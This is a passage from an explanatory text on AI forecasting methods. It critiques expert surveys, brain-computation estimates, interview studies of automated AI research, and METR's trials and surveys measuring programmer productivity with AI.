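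The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. A forecaster can qualify, for example, by finishing a year of a US intelligence agency's tournament in the top 2% for accuracy. Readers can compare these groups' answers with the experts' to see whether specialist knowledge makes a difference. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of forecasts. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

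Many of LEAP's questions have answers that people will be able to look up. AI Impacts' questions are harder to settle because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system within a year that does the task. When no laboratory has tried, people can keep disagreeing about whether the forecast came true.

For questions with no agreed measurement, the institute asks experts to predict what the panel will conclude later. This avoids arguments about definitions, but the resulting number is easy to misread. The institute originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this after criticism from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched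 the rapid scenario.

An expert could give that answer for different reasons. She might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to disagree. Or she might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone acknowledges it, and expect nobody to choose that scenario otherwise. Her probability of rapid progress could be zero in the first case and is 23% in the second.

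LEAP also uses the panel's later opinion to decide whether artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That seems easier than AI Impacts' milestone, which covers every task, including physical ones, and whose newest date is 2042. Yet the experts' date is eight years later, even though they answered after 16 more months of AI progress. Differences in how the two organisations combine answers may explain part of this gap, but asking about occupations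 may have made people more cautious here as well.

### The panel's forecasts so far

LEAP's best-known forecasts are for 2030 and beyond, so there is still little evidence of how accurate it is. One of the first useful checks uses METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

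Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months, as in METR's original chart. With the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. If this faster trend holds, all three groups guessed much too low, and the experts did hardly better than the public. METR updated its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed, so some panelists could have had newer data than others.

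The institute also asked when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date doesn't fit well with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. If the horizon then doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling time of about 15 months.

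Some slowdown is plausible, and the medians of separate questions needn't be exactly consistent. But a slowdown this sudden suggests that many experts answered each question without working out what it implied for the other. A forecaster can catch this in an interview by pointing out the implied growth rate and asking the expert which answer they want to keep.

### Researchers who aren't forecasters

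Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Grace adds in the FAQ that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's average might still be good.

Averaging the answers in these surveys reduces error less than the number of respondents suggests. Researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors are correlated, as are the errors of forecasts based on METR's data. If the correlation between respondents' errors were only 0.1, averaging 1,580 answers would reduce error about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

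Expertise may even introduce a bias. AI Impacts asked researchers to name a job that would be among the last to become fully automatable. They most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). People in many lines of work probably see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other jobs. The researchers may still be right, since they know better than outsiders how much of a programmer's job isn't writing code.

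Grace gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed this to be false, whether or not the worried researchers are right. Second, any decision about AI policy rests on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

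The first argument is convincing because it treats the answers as a measure of opinion, which a survey can provide. The second supports using the dates only when nothing better is available, and better sources exist for many shorter-term questions. A forecaster estimating the length of tasks AI will be able to complete next year should start from measurements. When choosing whose judgement to add, tests that compare domain experts with superforecasters are a better guide than job titles.

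No measured trend leads directly to a date when machines can do everything, so surveys will probably remain an input to forecasts of it. The direction in which survey answers change is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. From 2023 to 2024, the date moved 5 years earlier for all tasks and 18 years earlier for all occupations, so researchers came to expect faster progress under either wording. But depending on the wording, a planner would read that machines will probably match people in the 2040s or at the end of the century.

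## Interviews with experts on brain computation and automated AI research

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for automating every occupation is decades later than the date for automating every task, and the organisers can't explain the gap. An interviewer could have asked respondents for their reasons. Interviewers can also ask what an expert means by a number and where it came from, which helps most when nobody has measured the quantity. Two such quantities are the computing power needed to match the human brain and how much faster AI would progress if it took over AI research.

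### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. As part of that work, Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. That amount may be more than the minimum needed. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

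Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, imitating them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He estimates that computing when each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He expects learning to fit within this range and other brain processes to add little.

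The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, but he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the classifier falls short of a person. Using guesses he calls "very made-up", he estimated that the whole brain would need 10¹³ to 3 ×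 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The limit method estimates an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second.

Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and infers their processing power from that. One version gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less, and another gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate.

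He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do the brain's work, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. These probabilities are his own judgement after weighing the arguments and the experts' opinions of them. He did not use a formula to combine the four methods.

### What the experts contributed

Carlsmith didn't try to interview a representative sample. Who took part depended on expertise, willingness to talk, recommendations from other interviewees and professional connections, some of them indirect. He thinks these selection effects plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. If so, forecasts based on his figure would tend to put the arrival of capable AI too early.

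Carlsmith's interviewees did very different work, and he fitted his questions to each person's. Of the 33 outside experts he thanks by name, 25 are listed under neuroscience and eight under other fields. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Dong Song* (2019) covers building prostheses for the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Its *Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) covers large-scale brain simulations, and its *Professor Eve Marder* (2020) covers models of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small nerve circuit in crustaceans. Open Philanthropy published summaries of the conversations with the experts' approval, so readers can check how Carlsmith used what they told him.

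In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, the neuroscientist gave three estimates of the brain's computation. The lowest starts from vision, which takes up roughly half the brain and which computers can largely handle with modest hardware. If the other half isn't much harder, existing computers might already be powerful enough. The middle estimate multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 synapses each and ten signals a second, which gives 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. The highest treats every neuron as a small neural network and comes to 10²⁰. Kording put the difference between these approaches at about ten orders of magnitude, compared with four in Carlsmith's preferred range.

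Kording's middle estimate is close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ only because Kording assumed a higher firing rate, so it isn't independent support for that figure. Kording used ten signals a second, and with Carlsmith's rates his calculation gives only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. A forecaster who had collected only the experts' final numbers would have missed this tenfold or larger difference in an input. Kording also said that including glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would only double the estimate. Other uncertainties are so much larger that a forecaster can safely leave glia for later.

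Other conversations affected the methods themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* gives the lower of the two communication estimates. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons. That is a tenth of the memory bandwidth of a V100, an AI chip of the time that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He also explained that Landauer's principle can't provide an upper bound on its own, because a computer can in theory perform very complicated calculations while erasing almost no bits. Carlsmith's report makes the same point and relies instead on arguments about what biological hardware could plausibly achieve. Christiano found such arguments strong enough to be very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP per second would be enough.

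Stephen Larson thought the evidence didn't justify any conclusion. He co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* reports that no model yet captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. He thought anyone who simplifies the biology has to show that the simplification works, and that the most demanding estimate should be the default until then. Larson also read a draft of the report, as did Adam Marblestone, a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. It helps to show critics a draft, because they can then object to what the author wrote as well as to what came up in conversation.

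Carlsmith used conversations like these to work out why the experts disagreed. Some start from simple models of neurons and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the biology and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. Since neither kind of evidence is available, the starting point largely determines the answer. Kording also offered another explanation, that people often take a position without much evidence if it makes their research more important.

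Carlsmith replies to the sceptics that deciding how to do neuroscience is different from betting on where it will lead. That seems right for a forecaster, who has to give a number, but Larson's objection is still a good reason to give a wide range.

The notes from the conversations with Kording, Christiano and Larson show how the experts widened the range of possibilities and qualified a method. They don't record Carlsmith's estimate before and after each conversation, so readers can't tell whether anyone changed his figure of 10¹⁵. An interviewer can easily fix this by writing down a provisional estimate before each interview and another afterwards.

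### From brain estimates to dates

Carlsmith mentions that his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose later forecast of METR's time horizons appears above, drew on his analysis to forecast when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. Training a system takes far more compute than running it once. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture took a billion times as much to train.

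Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does makes the forecast date uncertain too. The mechanistic range spans a factor of 10,000. If the compute needed to train a system is proportional to the compute needed to run it, and the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, that range corresponds to 5.7 years. If a larger model also needs proportionally more training data, the required training compute rises with the square of the brain estimate, and the range covers 11.4 years. The interviews could therefore help a forecaster decide how wide a range of dates to give, though they couldn't settle the date.

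The older method of counting a company's digital workers divides the company's computing power by these estimates of the brain's. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, an Nvidia H100 would count as about one brain, but at the two ends of Carlsmith's preferred range, it would count as 100 brains or a hundredth of one. He warns against drawing such conclusions about particular computers, which also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that somebody must create.

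### Three studies of automated AI research

Estimates of brain computation concern the hardware that AI might need. Three interview studies examine how AI could speed up its own development by taking over research and development (R&D). They are *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), by Owen, who works at Epoch AI; *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought; and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Field, Douglas and Krueger.

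| | Owen | Forethought | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Interviews held | By August 2024 | March 2024 | August and September 2025 |
| Number invited | Not given | Not given | 182 |
| Found through | Publications, existing contacts, referrals | Existing contacts | Publications, workshops, existing contacts, referrals |
| Where they worked | Large AI companies (3), open-source projects (2), universities (2), a start-up (1) | Leading AI companies, now or previously | Leading AI companies (7, plus 4 former staff), universities (9), other companies (3), non-profits (2) |
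| Main question | Which research tasks could AI automate within five years? | How much faster would progress be if AI did all the research? | What would automated AI research look like, and how risky would it be? |

**Owen** asked participants to describe a typical working day and predict what AI would automate in the next five years. He then showed them two test tasks for AI agents and asked how much of their time they would save if an agent could do such work. One task is to replace part of a language model with a version that uses less compute, then measure the result. The other is to fix a timing error in code that runs on AI chips.

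Two participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected AI to have only a modest effect on research. When asked about an agent that could run well-defined experiments, one participant said it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two pessimists thought even an agent able to pass the tests wouldn't help much, partly because researchers learn what they need to know about an experiment by writing the code themselves. They didn't necessarily expect less capable AI than the others did.

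Owen acknowledges that the participants' estimates of time saved are approximate and speculative. Just over two years later, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks without help. That is more automation than most of Owen's participants seemed to expect by 2029.

Forethought asked researchers to imagine that AI research had already been automated, rather than asking when that would happen. In its scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of an AI company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The company does 900 times as much thinking, but its compute for experiments grows only at the usual rate. The interviewers asked each researcher how long one of their past projects would have taken in this scenario, then how long the whole field would take to make several years' worth of normal progress.

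| Researcher | Answer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 | 1.5 |
| | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 30 years in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10 |
| | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 |
| | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises this as progress 2 to 20 times faster, but the researchers disagreed about an important point that isn't visible in that range. The fourth expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, while the first and fifth expected progress to keep speeding up. The fifth researcher's answers are also not quite consistent, which a follow-up question would have cleared up. If three years' worth of progress takes a year and ten years' worth might also take a year, the last seven years' worth might take no time.

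Most of the five participants named the time needed to run experiments as the main bottleneck. The script included a question about which bottlenecks had "prevented it from going even faster", which encouraged people to think about them, but it also included one about how they might get around each bottleneck. One participant was "glad to hear" that others had mentioned compute, so at least one interviewer seems to have passed on other people's answers. It is better to share those at the end of an interview. Forethought says that the sample best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade.

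**Field and colleagues** asked about the widest range of topics, with 14 main questions on how automated research might arrive, whether companies would keep it to themselves and what governments should do. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster. Another eight came from conference workshops, and ten from referrals and contacts made through a training programme in AI safety.

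Staff at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants offered several reasons for this. Company staff had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics remember decades of broken promises and work in a culture that rewards criticism. These reasons don't settle which side is right, but a forecaster who interviews only one side will probably get a misleadingly narrow range.

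Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because many participants came from papers, workshops and networks where people already discuss the subject. Counts within the sample can also be unclear. The paper's abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. The results section says that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, or ten people, expected companies to keep such models internal. One author developed the categories alone, and the authors used the AI model Claude to classify answers for the charts, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed with the results.

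### Tasks, bottlenecks and reasons

The interviews provided a list of what AI researchers do, which benchmark scores and compute figures don't. Owen's participants described creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating and studying other people's work. Creating hypotheses takes little time but matters a lot, while coding and debugging take up much of the day.

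A forecaster can use such a list to break a vague question into inputs. If AI does a share s of someone's work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the work goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

The participant who expected to save 60% of the time would work 2.5 times as fast. If the other participant's "hours or days in a multi-month project" means saving three days out of 60, the speed-up is only 1.05 times. Both judged the same test task, so the forecaster now knows to investigate how much time researchers spend on work like this. Owen suggests measuring it by recording researchers' screens.

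By the same formula, a project that spends a third of its time waiting for experiments could go at most three times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Three of Owen's eight participants, most of Forethought's five and 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 raised compute as a possible constraint. Participants in the two larger studies also tended to think that choosing good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. These patterns are encouraging, but the three studies asked different questions, and because they anonymised their participants, readers can't tell whether some people took part in more than one.

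Interviews can also reveal that people are interpreting the same question differently. Forethought's participants estimated how much faster experiments would go if they never had bugs, and their answers ranged from 5% faster to five times as fast. Some pointed out that "bug" could mean a coding error or, more broadly, an experiment that asked the wrong question. An average of their estimates would have mixed the two meanings.

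An interviewee's figure may come from a source the forecaster already has. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that task length was doubling about every four months, and planned on that basis. But the researcher was quoting METR, so the remark isn't independent evidence. It is still useful because it shows that someone inside a leading company found METR's trend credible enough to plan around.

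### Choosing whom to interview

Before choosing interviewees, it helps to read about the dispute and list its main positions and the jobs that give people a view of it. The forecaster can then look for at least one good advocate of each position and one person in each job. The range of jobs matters because people describe the problems they meet. In Owen's study, only the two participants closest to large-scale training described organising and running experiments as a major part of the work. Without those two, this task would hardly have appeared in his list. Company staff may know the most about such work, but they have a stake in the answer, which is another reason to interview people outside the companies as well.

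Reading beforehand also improves the questions. The interviewer can skip what the expert has already published and ask about a specific disagreement with another expert, which usually gets a more useful answer than asking for general thoughts. Owen's test tasks worked well because all eight participants could react to the same concrete examples. Forethought emailed its scenario to participants beforehand, so they had time to think about it.

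An expert who starts with a number may spend the rest of the interview defending it, so it helps to ask for reasons and sources first. Explaining what drives the answer also gives the expert something to base the number on. This is why it was sensible for Forethought to begin with a project the person remembered and then move on to the whole field. Once the expert gives a number, it is useful to ask what it measures, where it came from and what would change it. A formal panel is better than a series of conversations for collecting comparable probabilities.

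Referrals are often the only way to reach busy people, but experts tend to suggest colleagues who share their views. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who "might have a different angle, or disagree". It also helps to start from several unconnected people and limit how many interviews come from any one chain of referrals.

Keep a list of everyone invited, including those who declined or never answered. Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of the people they invited. They don't say how the other 157 were divided between companies and universities, so readers can't tell whether sceptics were less willing to talk. There is some reason to suspect it, because one participant said that academics who raise these ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A simple log would contain:

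- for each person invited, their job, their known position, how the forecaster found them, who referred them, and whether they agreed, declined or didn't reply
- for each interview, the date, the questions as asked, the sources the person named, any points nobody had made before, and the forecaster's estimate before and after
- what the person agreed to make public, and any corrections they made to the notes

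Approved notes like Open Philanthropy's are especially valuable because other forecasters can use them. All three studies of AI R&D offered anonymity, which may get franker answers from people who worry about how their employers would react. But it prevents readers from checking who was speaking and whether they had a reason to favor one answer.

### How many interviews are enough?

If a share p of some population holds a view and a forecaster interviews n people drawn at random, the chance of hearing the view at least once is:

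1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share who hold the view | 5 interviews | 8 interviews | 25 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% | 99.6% |

Interviews with eight randomly chosen experts would miss a view held by one expert in ten 43% of the time. A forecaster would need 29 interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing it. A forecaster who hears a view from one of eight interviewees also learns almost nothing about how common it is, since it could be anything from a fringe opinion to the view of a large minority.

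These figures assume random selection, and referral chains reduce them. Suppose that four out of five referrals lead to someone who shares the referrer's view and the fifth leads to a person drawn at random. For a view held by 10% of people, a single chain of 25 interviews starting from a random person has a 45% chance of including it, compared with 93% under random selection. Five separate chains of five have a 61% chance, which rises to 83% if asking for people who disagree cuts the share of like-minded referrals to two in five. These referral proportions are invented, but participants in Field et al. did report that their colleagues tended to think as they did.

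Researchers who conduct interviews often stop when new ones no longer add new themes, a point called saturation. Saturation is a more useful test than a fixed number of interviews, because a simple subject needs fewer than a complicated one.

Forecasters can easily declare saturation too early. If one person in ten would raise a point nobody has mentioned, five random interviews will miss it 59% of the time. In a referral chain, a run of familiar answers may only mean that the forecaster has exhausted one circle of acquaintances. It is therefore better to check for saturation separately among, say, company staff and academics, and then to interview a few people found outside the original referral chain. If they raise something new, the forecaster has not reached saturation.

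The forecaster can use the log to estimate roughly how likely the next point is to be new. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of points that have come up exactly once, divided by the total number of times anyone has made any point. If interviewees have made 60 points, counting repeats, and nine of them came up only once, the next point has about a 15% chance of being new. The estimate also assumes that interviewees were chosen more or less at random, so if they were found through referrals, the true figure for the wider field is probably higher. The calculation works only if the log includes points that just one person made, which are easy to drop from a summary of recurring themes. None of the three studies reports how many new points each interview added, so readers can't tell whether five, eight or 25 conversations were enough.

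## Programmer productivity: what people report and what trials measure

Owen's interviewees estimated how much of their own time AI would save, but nobody could check their estimates. Some checks are possible for programmers. Researchers have used trials, surveys and records of the code people produce to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance due to access to AI. Their results for 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a threefold gain, partly because the studies measure different things.

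### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. A randomized trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. METR recruited 16 programmers to work on open-source software they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

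Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. By their own time records, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because the developers' forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI were, by chance, slightly harder.

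Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown:

| Who estimated the effect of AI | When | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | Beforehand | 38% less |
| The 16 developers | Before each task | 24% less |
| The 16 developers | After the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | | 19% more |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer, so carelessness is not a good explanation for their errors. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general either. But they didn't know how AI changed those times. A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without AI, and vice versa.

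Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best, where an assistant could help least.

Other trials had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a random subset of 4,867 developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the developers, tools and outcome measures were different. A count of completed tasks can rise because people divide their work into smaller pieces, whereas METR's developers defined each task before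 the coin flip.

METR's trial tested AI tools that few programmers still use, so its 19% figure is an outdated estimate of AI's effect on programmers. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. Since then, many programmers have switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task by themselves. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is less dated, though it comes from only 16 people.

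### Why METR didn't trust its second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial's data as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

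Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but the change since the first trial is hard to explain by chance. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 for the original group to 0.82 for those who returned, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, the drop is between about 5% and 50%. The comparison is rough because six of the original 16 didn't return and the tasks were new.

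Selection effects are a bigger problem than chance. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

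To see how withholding affects the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 1.9 hours each and the other three take half an hour each.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.8 | 26% |
| Eight, leaving out two that AI does quickly | 16 | 13.8 | 14% |
| Only the seven that AI barely helps with | 14 | 13.3 | 5% |

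The coin flip can't fix this, because it comes after the developer has chosen what to submit. The trial would correctly measure the effect on the submitted tasks, but a forecaster wants to know the effect on all ten.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them if they had to work without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This problem is worse in one respect, because it undoes the randomization. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier, and working with AI looks slower by comparison.

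Running several agents at once made the reported times hard to interpret. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does something else for 40 minutes while it works, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. She could report 20 minutes or an hour. If the task would have taken her 40 minutes by hand, AI either halved the time or made it 50% longer, depending on which figure she reports.

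METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. TFD (2026), a pseudonymous outsider, reanalyzed the data to estimate how far off they might be in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD finds a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the sample, and that they resembled the biggest gainers in the data, TFD gets about 20%.

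TFD uses assumptions that favour a high figure, but the figure could still be too low. The adjustment fills the gaps with the largest effects in the sample, while the effects on tasks that developers withheld may be larger and can't be recovered from the data. The developer who withheld 20-hour tasks described a 90% saving.

METR has considered several new designs. Paying more for a shorter experiment might reduce refusals. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to join. A third option is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Participants with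 Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, and nobody could hold back a task. But the 1.8 is one model's advantage over another on a single task with an easily measured goal. Someone would still have to do the work without AI to measure how much Fable 5 adds compared with no AI.

### Speed and value in a survey of 349 people

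Asking people how much AI speeds them up is much easier than getting them to work without it for a trial. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, carried out from February to April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

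Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website in four hours that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends the other 36 hours of her week on work that AI doesn't affect, doing the same work without AI would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she seems 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she wouldn't have built the website. If it's worth as much to her as five hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of usual work to 41, or by 2.5%.

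The same bias affects estimates based on records of AI-assisted work. In a February analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) treats the time saved as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI makes the same point about estimating how long an engineer would need to reproduce such work, since without AI engineers would build less or build something different.

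Value is closer to what most forecasters want to know, but it's harder to judge. METR asked about it in three ways:

- how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

Someone who says they would have produced half the value in a month should also say that equally valuable work would have taken about two months. In practice, answers to the two questions differed noticeably. The range from 1.4 to 2 therefore comes from how the question was worded, and a forecaster shouldn't read it as a margin of error.

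The respondents were also a convenience sample. METR found them through GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code), university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so if half of those who replied said their output had doubled, the true share among everyone emailed could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. METR's staff and their contacts replied far more often, and staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. Enthusiasts who finish surveys about AI may have pushed the median up, and METR's staff and contacts may have pushed it down. Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers, so the medians don't describe programmers in particular.

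METR checked for careless answers and removed ten people whose responses were badly inconsistent. It also reviewed the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Most people each gave fairly consistent answers, but that only shows that they have a settled belief. The developers in the first trial were also consistent, expecting to save 24% of their time and afterwards believing they had saved 20%.

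The error from that trial may not be a reliable correction for the survey. METR knows of no other study that has compared reported and measured gains for the same people, and the error may be quite different with agents. The developers in the trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 would reduce the survey's speed gain from 3 to 2.

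As with METR's time horizons, the growth may be more reliable than the level, because exaggeration by a constant factor cancels out. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers imply that value rose by 54% in the first year, with another 25% expected in the second. The 2025 figure is less reliable because people recalled it a year later. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace memories with answers given at the time.

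METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Informal polls do neither. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff estimated in such polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

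### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programming leaves detailed records, so researchers can also count what people produce, such as commits, pull requests and releases. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main version, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added. A release is a version packaged for users.

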